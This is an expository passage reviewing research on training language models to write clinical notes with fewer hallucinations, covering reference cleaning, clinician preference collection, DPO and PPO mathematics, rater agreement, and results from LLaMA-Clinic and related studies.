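Training Llama 2 on cleaned texts reduced its hallucinations by 40% without making it leave out more information. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only 20 patients and the number of hallucinations varied widely between them. The model trained on cleaned texts also used more medical jargon, with 1.68 terms per patient compared with 1.05.

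In a fictional case in the paper, the Llama 2 model trained on the original texts generated an instruction for a patient to increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the source. The model trained on cleaned texts did not make this error, but both models generated an incorrect instruction to continue antibiotics at home, so cleaning did not remove all such errors.

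GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones. The original examples may have made it slightly worse, but the differences are too small to be sure. An instructed model that can already carry out the request has less to gain from examples, and it can copy their faults.

ROUGE gives higher scores to the imitation that causes the problem. If a reference contains an unsupported fact, a model that happens to include it scores higher than one that leaves it out. LED, an older model that the team fine-tuned on about 80,000 original texts, had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.438, compared with 0.383 for GPT-4 without examples. But on all five questions, including consistency with the source, the medical students rated GPT-4 clearly higher than an LED model trained on about 21,000 texts.

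Yue and colleagues give an example where this may have happened. A fine-tuned BioMamba model wrote the discharge sections for a patient who had had surgery on the arteries of the leg. Its medication list began with aspirin, atorvastatin and metoprolol, which the team describes as consistent with care after such surgery. The real list begins with clopidogrel and an antibiotic. The printed part of the input covers only the complaint and the procedure, and mentions none of these drugs. The output still had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the three models compared, at 23.05%.

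### Cleaning or replacing the references

Marking the doctors' 100 texts took each student 30 hours, or 18 minutes per text, plus 6 hours to settle disagreements. At that rate, marking the 80,000 texts LED was trained on would take about 24,000 hours per person.

Wang and colleagues avoided this work by replacing the references. Physicians agreed on a format for a good note, and Gemini wrote new notes in that format from the transcripts. The team considered having physicians correct these notes but decided that this would take too long and the notes were good enough. Gemini could use only the transcript, so it was less likely than a doctor to add outside facts, but any errors it made became part of the training data.

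This approach also depends on complete transcripts. Wang and colleagues point out that ACI-BENCH's scripted conversations may contain everything a note needs, but in a real visit a busy doctor may not explain all their reasoning to the patient. The model would then have to leave gaps in the assessment and plan or guess.

Newer models still hallucinate. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counted errors in 100 discharge report summaries written by each of several openly available models. Phi3 added 150 unsupported facts and contradicted its source 111 times. DeepSeekv2 added only 46 but contradicted its source 102 times. Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts can still increase hallucinations, and it nearly doubled them in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026).

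Other researchers now correct the model's output instead of its training texts. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system in which a language model marks unsupported passages in a draft summary before revision. The model is instructed not to rely on clinical knowledge or plausible inference, so even a sensible dose counts as an error if nobody recorded it.

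## Training on clinicians' preferences: the method

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj point out in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) that in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a hallucination adds no more to the loss than a small grammatical slip. But a clinician comparing two drafts can reject one because it has "penicillin" where the patient said "sulfa". Preference training uses such judgements and applies them to text the model wrote itself, so the model learns from its own mistakes.

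### Choosing and rating

In a pairwise choice, a clinician reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such choices for 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. Ordinary users had already marked the answers they preferred, but the team had three physicians judge each pair again, and the physicians agreed with the users only 60% to 64% of the time. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per question. These figures seem to include reviewing written criteria for each answer. Judging notes would take longer, because the clinician must first read the transcript of the visit.

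A choice records which output is better, but not why or by how much. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians picked one of two answers to a clinical question and also rated both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, and no higher on accuracy in 39%. Most of these were ties, and the chosen answer was rated more harmful in only 4%. A tie may mean that both answers were safe, but two dangerous answers can also tie, and the choice between them looks the same in the training data as a choice between two good ones.

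The same team tried to predict the choices from different sets of features. Length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first set "surface" features, but that label understates the importance of completeness, since omitting an allergy from a clinical note is a serious fault.

Wang and colleagues, who had fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on outpatient visits, gave physicians three drafts of each note section and asked them to pick the best and the worst. Those two choices rank all three drafts, so one reading of the transcript yields three pairwise comparisons instead of one. With five drafts, the same two choices would settle seven of the ten possible comparisons. Labelling was still the most time-consuming step in developing the model.

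The physicians were told to judge whether a draft accurately reflected the conversation, and to ignore errors of medical knowledge that were already in the conversation. Faithfully reporting a doctor's mistaken remark should therefore not count against a draft. The physicians also considered the format and whether the note was ready for clinical use, so each choice reflected several qualities.

Asking clinicians to explain their preferences costs more than asking for the preferences alone. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians pick the best and worst of three to five notes, then write a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note for that visit should contain. A language model scored both notes three times with the rubric, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.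 About half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and each accepted rubric took about 18 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The scoring model may have caused some of the failures, but clinicians also struggled to tell similar notes apart, and one described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

Ratings are the easiest judgements to collect, because users can leave them while they work. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) draws on star ratings and comments that users of a commercial AI scribe left for about 22,000 visits, but the company had only 506 pairs of note sections on which at least two of its clinical experts agreed. Ratings can also show that two notes are both poor, which a choice between the two cannot. However, doctors may give the same note different ratings, and a rating of the whole note does not show where the error is.

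### Learning from clinicians' edits

Clinicians who use an AI scribe already correct its drafts, so collecting their corrections takes almost no extra work. Unlike a low rating, a correction also shows exactly what was wrong or missing. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the software wrote "chest pain" both for a patient who had it and for one who did not, and the users changed the drafts to "Confirms chest pain" and "Denies chest pain".

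In 2023, Yao and colleagues developed sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), a way to train on such edits. SALT lines up the draft with the edited version and sorts the tokens into those the clinician kept, deleted or added. Training makes the kept and added tokens more probable and the deleted ones less probable. If the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the model learns to avoid "takes", "one" and "daily" at those points, but not "patient" or "aspirin".

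For a deleted token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −ln(1 − p). The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and falls to 0.11 when p is 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited note would never lower the token's probability directly, because the note does not include the deleted words.

Yao and colleagues trained on 70 notes that seven physicians had edited in their normal work. With T5, an older and fairly small language model, training on both the drafts and the edits gave a ROUGE-1 score of 58.4 on other edited notes, compared with 57.8 for training on the edited text alone. The gain is small, and ROUGE measures similarity to the edited notes regardless of why the physicians made the edits. They acknowledge that an edit may correct an error or merely reflect a doctor's taste. If a doctor always changes "denies" to "reports no", the model will learn this as readily as it learns a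 corrected dose.

### How far clinicians agree

All three *ClinAlign* physicians chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The reported kappa was 0.47, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

How much clinicians agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They gave the same score 48.7% of the time and were within one point 88.8% of the time. Their scores matched in 90% of cases for medical jargon but in only 25% for the accuracy of the diagnosis. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed fairly well on whether an answer was correct, with an average kappa of 0.61. They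 agreed much less on how difficult the questions were (0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two raters).

Judging a statement against a given text seems easier than judging it against one's own knowledge. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), agreement (alpha) was 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement, but 0.51 on whether a statement was factually correct. This is a reason to use instructions like those of Wang and colleagues, which base the judgement on the conversation.

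More careful raters would not remove all the disagreement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that clinicians can have defensible reasons to differ on whether a note is complete enough. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations, in which three urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Severity grades also depend partly on who gives them. In *One note in three* (2026), two clinicians graded errors by AI scribes on the same written scale, and one tended to give higher grades than the other. They graded different errors, though, which may explain some of the difference.

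Senior and junior doctors can have opposite preferences. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), doctors compared an AI system's answers with those of the doctors who had written up the cases. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred the AI's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55%, and residents, who were still in training, in 67%. A developer who recruits mainly residents because their time is cheaper would therefore train the model towards different answers than one who recruits mainly consultants.

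Agreement may also fall as models improve. For each visit, Shah and colleagues ranked the same ten notes with each of two clinicians' rubrics. With early versions of the software, the two rankings put roughly three quarters of note pairs in the same order. With later versions, whose notes scored higher, the share fell to about 70%. Clinicians easily agree on clear errors, and once those become rare, more of the remaining choices depend on taste.

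### From choices to scores

To train a model on choices, developers usually assume that each note has a hidden score, r, and that clinicians tend to prefer the note with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the same as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). If note A has a score of 1.2 and note B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the chance that a clinician prefers A is 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, so the scores have no fixed zero. A high score means that clinicians would probably prefer the note to others for the same visit, but it does not mean that the note is safe.

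A reward model learns to predict these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that gives a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its input is the source x and a note y. For each pair, with y₊ as the preferred note and y₋ as the rejected one, training reduces the loss:

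L = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

If the reward model gives the preferred note a score of 1.2 and the rejected note 0.4, the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.17, and training raises the preferred note's score relative to the rejected note's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score notes that no clinician has read.

The formula can represent disagreement among physicians. If two of three prefer note A and training counts each vote separately, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 2, or 0.69, which gives A a 67% chance of being preferred. *ClinAlign* used the majority choice instead, so it treated split and unanimous votes the same.

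The formula doesn't account for groups of clinicians with different standards. In the ophthalmology comparison, consultants preferred the AI's answers 36% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.58, while residents preferred them 67% of the time, which corresponds to +0.71. All raters together preferred them 52.7% of the time, a difference of only 0.11. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would score the two sets of answers about equally, although neither group judged them that way.

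### The penalty for drifting

The language model now has to learn to write notes with high scores. If it could change without limit, it might find strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, because the reward model has only learned from notes that resemble the starting model's. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

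Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of the starting model, and the average is over notes that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) over the same notes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π gives more probability to text that π₀ rarely writes.

The number β sets how heavily the software penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a note has become 7.4 times as probable as it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the software subtracts about 0.2 from the note's score if β is 0.1, and about 1 if β is 0.5. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model could give the same high-scoring answer every time.

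### Proximal policy optimization in outline

The software cannot calculate directly how a small change in the parameters would alter the score, because a note is a series of separate draws. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial and error. The usual method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes notes for a batch of transcripts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the drift penalty.
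3. Another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect at each point in a note.
4. The software makes tokens more probable if the result was better than expected and less probable if it was worse, but limits the size of each change.

A note that scores 1.2 counts as better than expected if the critic predicted 0.8, and worse than expected if it predicted 1.5. PPO is computationally demanding because it uses four networks: the model being trained, a fixed copy of that model, the reward model and the critic. Group-relative methods drop the critic and instead compare several outputs for the same request.

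*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) used this procedure for a medical chatbot without asking clinicians to label anything. The preferred answers came from physicians in existing online conversations, and a language model told to answer as a non-expert wrote the rejected ones. This produces tens of thousands of pairs at low cost, but because only the preferred answers are human-written, the reward model may partly learn to recognize human style. Having clinicians compare two drafts from the same model avoids that problem.

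### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model or a critic. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result, that the model with the best possible balance of reward and penalty is:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The best model multiplies each note's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible notes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many possible notes. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

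r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both notes have the same source, so the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting copy:

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₊ | x) ÷ π₀(y₊ | x)) − ln(π(y₋ | x) ÷ π₀(y₋ | x))])

Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable a note has become since training began. At the start, both are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred note's logarithm to 2, making that note about seven times as probable as before, and lowers the rejected note's to −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47.

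The drift penalty remains implicit in the comparison with the starting model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Training resembles supervised fine-tuning in that it uses a fixed set of pairs, without generating new notes. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence than those it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

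However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the preferred note would be less probable than before training. The probability that the two notes lose must go to other notes, which clinicians may never have read.

DPO also suits edited notes less well than pairs of separate drafts. Yao and colleagues tried it on their data with GPT-2, treating the original draft as rejected and the edited version as preferred. Its best ROUGE-1 score was 0.379, compared with 0.394 for SALT. They think this is because DPO penalizes the whole draft, although physicians had changed only about 6% of the tokens. The opening that both versions share cancels out of the loss, but after the first change the loss penalizes every later token in the draft, including the words that the physician kept.

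### What feedback can and cannot change

The equation for the best model also shows how far this training can change the model's output. Any single long note has a tiny probability, but the equation also applies to groups of notes with the same reward. Suppose a patient mentions a sulfa allergy, 20% of the model's drafts record it, and those drafts get one more point of reward than the others. With β at 0.5, their starting probability of 0.2 is multiplied by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or 7.39, which gives a weight of 1.48. The other drafts keep their weight of 0.8, so the best model records the allergy in 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.8), or 65%, of its drafts.

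| Starting probability | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 99.98% |
| One in a billion | 7 in a billion | 1 in 45,000 |

A weak penalty thus makes an occasional good habit nearly constant. Text that the model almost never writes remains negligibly rare at either setting. A larger reward could in theory make up for this, since two extra points with β at 0.1 would raise a probability of one in a billion to about a third. But the model must write the text before anyone can reward it, and the chance of that happening even once in 10,000 drafts is about one in 100,000.

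Feedback therefore changes how often the model writes things it could already write. It can make the model use the transcript more often, follow a format or leave out guesses, but it can't supply facts about the patient. In the earlier pneumonia example, a fine-tuned model advised five more days of antibiotics for about 30% of patients. If clinicians reject this advice because the source doesn't support it, and its reward drops by one point, the share falls to about 0.002% with β at 0.1. If they reward it because it makes the instructions look complete, the model gives it more often for all such patients. In either case, the model doesn't learn which patients' doctors had chosen five days.

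Corrections are a partial exception, because they introduce wording that the model did not produce. The physicians in Wang and colleagues' project could fix factual errors in the draft they preferred, and training then made the corrected text more probable. This can teach the model to include a kind of detail it usually misses, but the detail still has to be in each new patient's transcript.

### Why training usually starts after fine-tuning

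These limits are one reason preference training usually follows SFT. The plain LLaMA-2 model wrote such poor notes from transcripts that a physician comparing three of its outputs would often have had no usable note to choose. Fine-tuning first makes reasonable notes common enough that clinicians can spend their time comparing differences that matter.

The starting model is also the reference for the drift penalty. If it rarely writes notes, the penalty pulls the new model towards whatever the starting model writes instead. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs from the same fine-tuned model that training starts from. When they have only someone else's pairs and no such model, they first fine-tune on the preferred answers, which brings the starting model closer to the text that people judged.

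The model's writing changes during training, so old comparisons gradually become less relevant. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two rounds. In the second, physicians judged new drafts from the updated model.

### Judging invented notes

GatorTronGPT already writes text that looks like a clinical note when given a seed, so preference training could start from it without SFT, as long as the task remained continuing a seed. A clinician would compare two continuations of the same seed, but would have no transcript to check them against.

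The clinician would then have to judge whether all the statements in a passage fit one patient and whether the plan follows from the findings. Asking which passage looks more human would be a poor substitute, as the Florida physicians' test showed. Judging this logic takes longer than judging style, because the clinician has to read each passage to the end and compare distant sentences.

Clinicians may not agree very well. In *SimSUM* (Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester, 2024), five evaluators rated invented notes that GPT-4o wrote about patients with respiratory complaints. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for consistency, between 0.25 and 0.32 for realism, and 0.21 for clinical accuracy. It is encouraging that agreement was highest for consistency, the criterion closest to clinical logic, but a developer would still need several clinicians to judge each pair of notes.

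Practice might help raters agree. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), the raters judged invented case descriptions, but first they rated six training examples and discussed every disagreement. Raters of GatorTronGPT's text could use a similar session to decide whether a missing reason for a scan is an error or ordinary haste, and whether an unusual drug is a mistake or a legitimate choice.

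Comparing notes in pairs would also miss faults that appear only across a collection, such as the excess of penicillin allergies in the NHS England system. If clinicians slightly preferred notes about typical patients, training could make rare diseases appear even less often in the generated notes, even though each choice was reasonable. A larger β would limit this loss of variety but would also leave more of the illogical notes.

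## Training on clinicians' preferences: the results

LLaMA-Clinic is the final version of the LLaMA-2 model that Wang and colleagues trained to write outpatient notes from transcripts. Most of the earlier training used notes by Google's Gemini, and the last stage used physicians' choices between the model's own drafts. In a blinded comparison, other physicians rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes about as highly as notes by doctors. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much training on the physicians' choices contributed to these ratings. They described the project in a 2024 preprint and then in *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2025).

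### From discharge summaries to Gemini's notes

The team trained many versions of LLaMA-2 and took one through every stage. They started with the chat model and continued its pretraining on 0.2 billion tokens of hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, which resemble an outpatient assessment and plan more than the rest of a discharge summary does. Like training on full discharge summaries, this weakened the chat model's ability to follow requests. The team then applied SFT on about 680 visits, followed by three rounds of AI feedback on about 680 others.

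In each of these rounds, the model wrote notes for the visits, and the team paired every note with Gemini's note for the same visit. The team then trained the model with DPO, always treating Gemini's note as preferred and the model's own as rejected, without anyone choosing between them. They reviewed notes by hand in each round to check that Gemini's were better overall. For the next round, the updated model wrote new notes, while Gemini's stayed the same. Wang and colleagues call this method DistillDirect. Its advantage over ready-made pairs from other models is that the rejected notes contain the model's current mistakes.

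These are the model's ROUGE-1 scores, with Gemini's notes as the reference:

| Stage | Subjective section | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 0.359 | 0.454 |
| After hospital courses | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| After SFT | 0.348 | 0.306 |
| After AI feedback, round 1 | 0.425 | 0.433 |
| After AI feedback, round 2 | 0.480 | 0.514 |
| After AI feedback, round 3 | 0.488 | 0.518 |
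| After physicians' choices, rounds 1 and 2 | not reported | not reported |

After SFT, the model still scored lower than the chat model it came from, especially on the assessment and plan. The first two rounds of AI feedback produced most of the improvement, and the third added less than 0.01 to either score.

Lowering the sampling temperature achieved part of this gain without further training. The scores in the table come from notes generated at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, the model trained only with SFT scored 0.439 on the subjective section and 0.483 on the assessment and plan. For the assessment and plan, this was a gain of 0.18, compared with 0.21 from three rounds of AI feedback. The feedback still helped at the lower temperature, but by only 0.10 on the subjective section and 0.06 on the assessment and plan. DPO and a lower temperature partly do the same thing, since both shift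 probability towards text that the model already favours.

The base version of LLaMA-2 did just as well with the same feedback. Without the hospital courses, it reached 0.499 and 0.494 after SFT and the AI rounds. The chat model reached 0.478 and 0.489 after the same steps, so it had lost its large initial advantage. Wang and colleagues question whether continued pretraining was worthwhile, since it used most of the project's computing time.

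DPO was also unstable on so few visits. In an early attempt, a smaller model's score on the assessment and plan fell from 0.489 to 0.092 between the first and second rounds. The model had begun to write subjective sections when asked for a plan, and often wrote nothing at all. The models ranked every training pair correctly by halfway through the first pass over the data, which suggests they were overfitting, or learning those specific pairs rather than a general pattern. Reducing the size of each adjustment to a quarter solved most of the problem, but reducing it to a fortieth left the models almost unchanged.

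ROUGE scores were not much help in choosing between the best models. A physician on the team found the models' notes nearly indistinguishable, but thought the notes most like a real doctor's came from a model that scored 0.506 and 0.525, lower than the 0.545 and 0.560 of the highest-scoring model at that point. The physician thought the subjective sections might be good enough for clinical use, but found the medical reasoning in the assessment and plan weaker.

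### Two rounds with physicians

Three internal medicine physicians then judged drafts for 147 ACI-BENCH conversations, 80 of which the model had not trained on before. Each round involved 882 drafts, with three drafts for each of two sections per conversation. The team used the physicians' choices and corrections for DPO.

The physicians named false information and hallucinations as the most common problems. After the first round, two of the three noticed a significant improvement, with fewer hallucinations. This is the project's most direct evidence that physicians' choices helped, but it consists of two people's impressions, without a count of errors before and after. The physicians may also have expected an improvement, because the new drafts came from a model trained on their choices.

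Wang and colleagues followed one case through all the stages. In that case, the physicians' rounds changed details but kept the style and structure from the AI rounds. That would be a sensible division of labour, since the model can learn a format cheaply from Gemini's notes and physicians can concentrate on the facts. However, one case is not enough to show that the training usually worked this way.

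Even if hallucinations did become rarer, the cause may have been the physicians' corrections rather than their choices. Corrected drafts are good examples to imitate, so SFT on them alone, which the team did not try, might have had a similar effect.

Temperature also complicates the second round. In the first round, the model wrote all three drafts at a temperature of 0.6, but in the second the team used 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to make the drafts more varied. Physicians tended to prefer the drafts written at lower temperatures, so the model may have learned partly to write as it already did at a low temperature. For the final comparison, the team set the temperature to 0.2 anyway.

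### The blinded comparison

The three physicians who had judged the drafts also wrote notes for 40 other ACI-BENCH conversations, in the format the team had agreed on. Gemini and LLaMA-Clinic wrote notes for the same conversations. The team standardized spacing, capitalization and other formatting so that these would not reveal who wrote each note. Four other physicians read each conversation and then the three notes, unlabeled and in random order. They scored each note from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real-world use.

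LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored at least 3, meaning acceptable or better, in 92.8% of the individual evaluations. Its assessments and plans averaged 4.2 for readiness, the same as the physicians'. The abstract's statement that the two had "the same score" on this section seems to refer to readiness, because the scores on the other criteria differed slightly. LLaMA-Clinic scored 4.2 for completeness, compared with 4.1 for the physicians, and 4.2 for accuracy, compared with 4.3. The team did no significance tests because there were so few readers, and differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

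A score of 3 is a low standard for a grounded note. Under the scoring guide, a note with "acceptable" accuracy contains some minor content that is wrong, made up or unrelated to the conversation, and a note with "acceptable" readiness needs some editing. Under the guide, the best note for a reader might also be the one that needed the fewest edits, even if it had a minor error. The 92.8% is therefore roughly the share of evaluations in which a physician thought the note was usable after checking, and some of those notes contained hallucinations.

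One physician also assessed the possible harm from each note he had given less than full marks for accuracy or completeness. There were 31 such notes by LLaMA-Clinic, 39 by physicians and 22 by Gemini. He expected no harm from the notes by LLaMA-Clinic or the physicians, and mild to moderate harm from one of Gemini's. This is reassuring, but rare, serious errors would probably not appear in a sample of 40 conversations.

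The physicians' notes were also an easier target than notes from a real clinic, because the physicians, like the models, had only the transcript of a scripted visit.

Gemini scored highest on all three criteria, ahead of LLaMA-Clinic, which had been trained on Gemini's notes and then on physicians' feedback. Google's training of Gemini probably included human preferences, but its only input from these physicians was a prompt that described their format and gave one example. Good instructions were evidently enough for a stronger model to get better ratings than LLaMA-Clinic did after all its training. However, a hospital could run LLaMA-Clinic on its own computers, which helps to protect patients' privacy, and the team estimated that it would cost about a quarter as much to use as Gemini.

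### How much the physicians added

The readers compared LLaMA-Clinic with Gemini and with physicians, but not with the version of the model from before the rounds of physician feedback. Their ratings therefore don't show how much that feedback improved the notes, if at all. ROUGE scores for the final model would not have shown this either, because the reference notes were Gemini's. Correcting a mistake in a note could lower its score if Gemini had made the same mistake.

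Adding the earlier version to the comparison would have shown the combined effect of the two physician rounds. Those rounds also gave the model new conversations and six more passes over the data, and either might have helped regardless of who chose the preferred notes. To isolate the effect of the physicians' judgement, the team would also have needed a version trained with two more rounds of AI feedback on the same 147 conversations.

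The answer matters to hospitals that might copy the method, because labelling takes a lot of time. Wang and colleagues expect that a hospital with more conversations and feedback could improve on their results. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether the hospital would do better to spend its money on physicians' choices, corrected notes or a stronger starting model.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same tasks

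Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, made the kind of before-and-after comparison that is missing for LLaMA-Clinic. They fine-tuned two small instructed models, Llama 3 and Mistral, kept the best version of each, and then continued training it with DPO. They measured the results on four kinds of task, one of which, sorting patients' messages, has two parts:

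| | Llama 3: untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering medical exam questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarizing discharge notes (rating from 1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Deciding who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
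| Recognizing a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

(For Mistral's 0.52, the results section of the paper has 0.58 instead.)

DPO improved on SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. It did not help with urinary tract infections, where a simple rule gives the answer and SFT had already raised the scores almost to the maximum. DPO took two to four times as much computing as SFT.

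Summarization is the task closest to writing notes, but no clinician chose between summaries. The preferred summaries came from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from Llama 2, so DPO trained the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2. GPT-4 also rated the results, and its ratings rose slightly after DPO, by 0.13 points for Llama 3 and 0.10 for Mistral. Doctors might have agreed with those ratings, but the experiment did not test human feedback on summaries.

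The improvement on exam questions is better established, because at least two physicians graded each answer and they agreed 97.2% of the time. The preferences came from the answer key, with the correct answer preferred over a wrong option picked at random.

Sorting patients' messages came closest to using a clinician's judgement. One of the team's physicians had labelled real messages from Stanford's clinics as urgent or not, and as suitable for a physician or a medical assistant. But SFT used the same labels. With only two possible answers, the rejected one is always the other, so the preference pairs added no information to the labels. The gain must have come from how DPO uses the labels, or from the additional training and tuning.

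Savage and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong answers next to right ones helps a model recognize more complex patterns, but they did not test this explanation. More SFT would probably not have been enough, because they had already continued it until the error on separate examples stopped falling. Their results are a good reason to try DPO after SFT, but don't show that pairs chosen by clinicians work better than pairs from an answer key or another model.

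*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), the preprint of this research, includes a fifth task that the published version leaves out. The models had to choose between three causes of low blood sodium in 1,200 cases that differed only in three laboratory values. Llama 3 had an F1 score of 0.18 before and after SFT, and 0.27 after DPO, an increase that was not statistically significant. Mistral scored 0.18 before training, and 0.16 after both SFT and DPO. If these scores are averages over the three diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score about 0.17, so Mistral may have learned nothing about the numbers. These results suggest that preference pairs do not automatically teach a small model to interpret the doses and test results that are common in clinical notes.

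### Rewriting nursing notes

In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an instructed version of Mistral to rewrite real intensive-care nursing notes about heart-failure patients in clear, professional language. The task is grounded, with the original note as the source. For each of 7,070 notes from MIMIC-III, they had three versions: one written by GPT and verified by experts, one written by Mistral, and the original. They always ranked the versions in that order, which gives three pairs per note, or 21,210 in total. Nobody chose between versions of a particular note, so the experts' judgement entered the training through their checks on GPT's text.

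Clinical experts rated 100 notes from each model on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO raised Mistral's average from 65.2 to 79.6 for accuracy, from 62.8 to 77.3 for completeness and from 67.4 to 81.5 for logical consistency. GPT's verified versions scored 94.1 for accuracy. The team did not try SFT on those versions, so training Mistral only to imitate them might have raised its scores as much.

Ranking the original note last is a strange choice if the goal is accuracy. The original is the only source, so it cannot contain hallucinations by the usual definition. It may be badly organized and full of abbreviations, and training on the pairs mainly teaches the model to avoid those faults. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the original note has an accuracy score of 60, lower than both of the model's versions, so the score can't be measuring agreement with the source.

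The same example shows how a note can become clearer and less accurate. In the original, staff had reduced a patient's ventilator settings to 7.5 for the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, 22 for the pressure that pushes air in, and 50% for oxygen. After DPO, the model wrote that the pressure pushing air in had gone from 12 to 7.5, oxygen from 60% to 50%, and the ratio of breathing in to breathing out from 1:2 to 1:1.5. The original gives no earlier values, so the model made up all three starting values. It also assigned the 7.5 to the wrong pressure and left out the 22, so a colleague might think the patient needed much less help to breathe.

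Mistral's version before DPO also mislabelled both pressures, but it kept the two numbers and did not invent earlier ones. Fan and colleagues nevertheless present the version after DPO as substantially more accurate, though they acknowledge elsewhere that some false starting values remained. One example doesn't outweigh the ratings of 100 notes, but readers who compared the notes with GPT's version, or who paid most attention to fluency, could easily have missed errors like these.

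### Other uses of clinicians' preferences

Larger collections of clinicians' choices exist, but their owners have used them for other purposes. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu and colleagues turned physicians' comparisons into general principles for good answers and used these to train a model. It scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, beating the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. This is encouraging evidence that clinicians' judgements can improve a model on cases they have not read. But the model answered health questions, which require medical knowledge more than agreement with a particular transcript.

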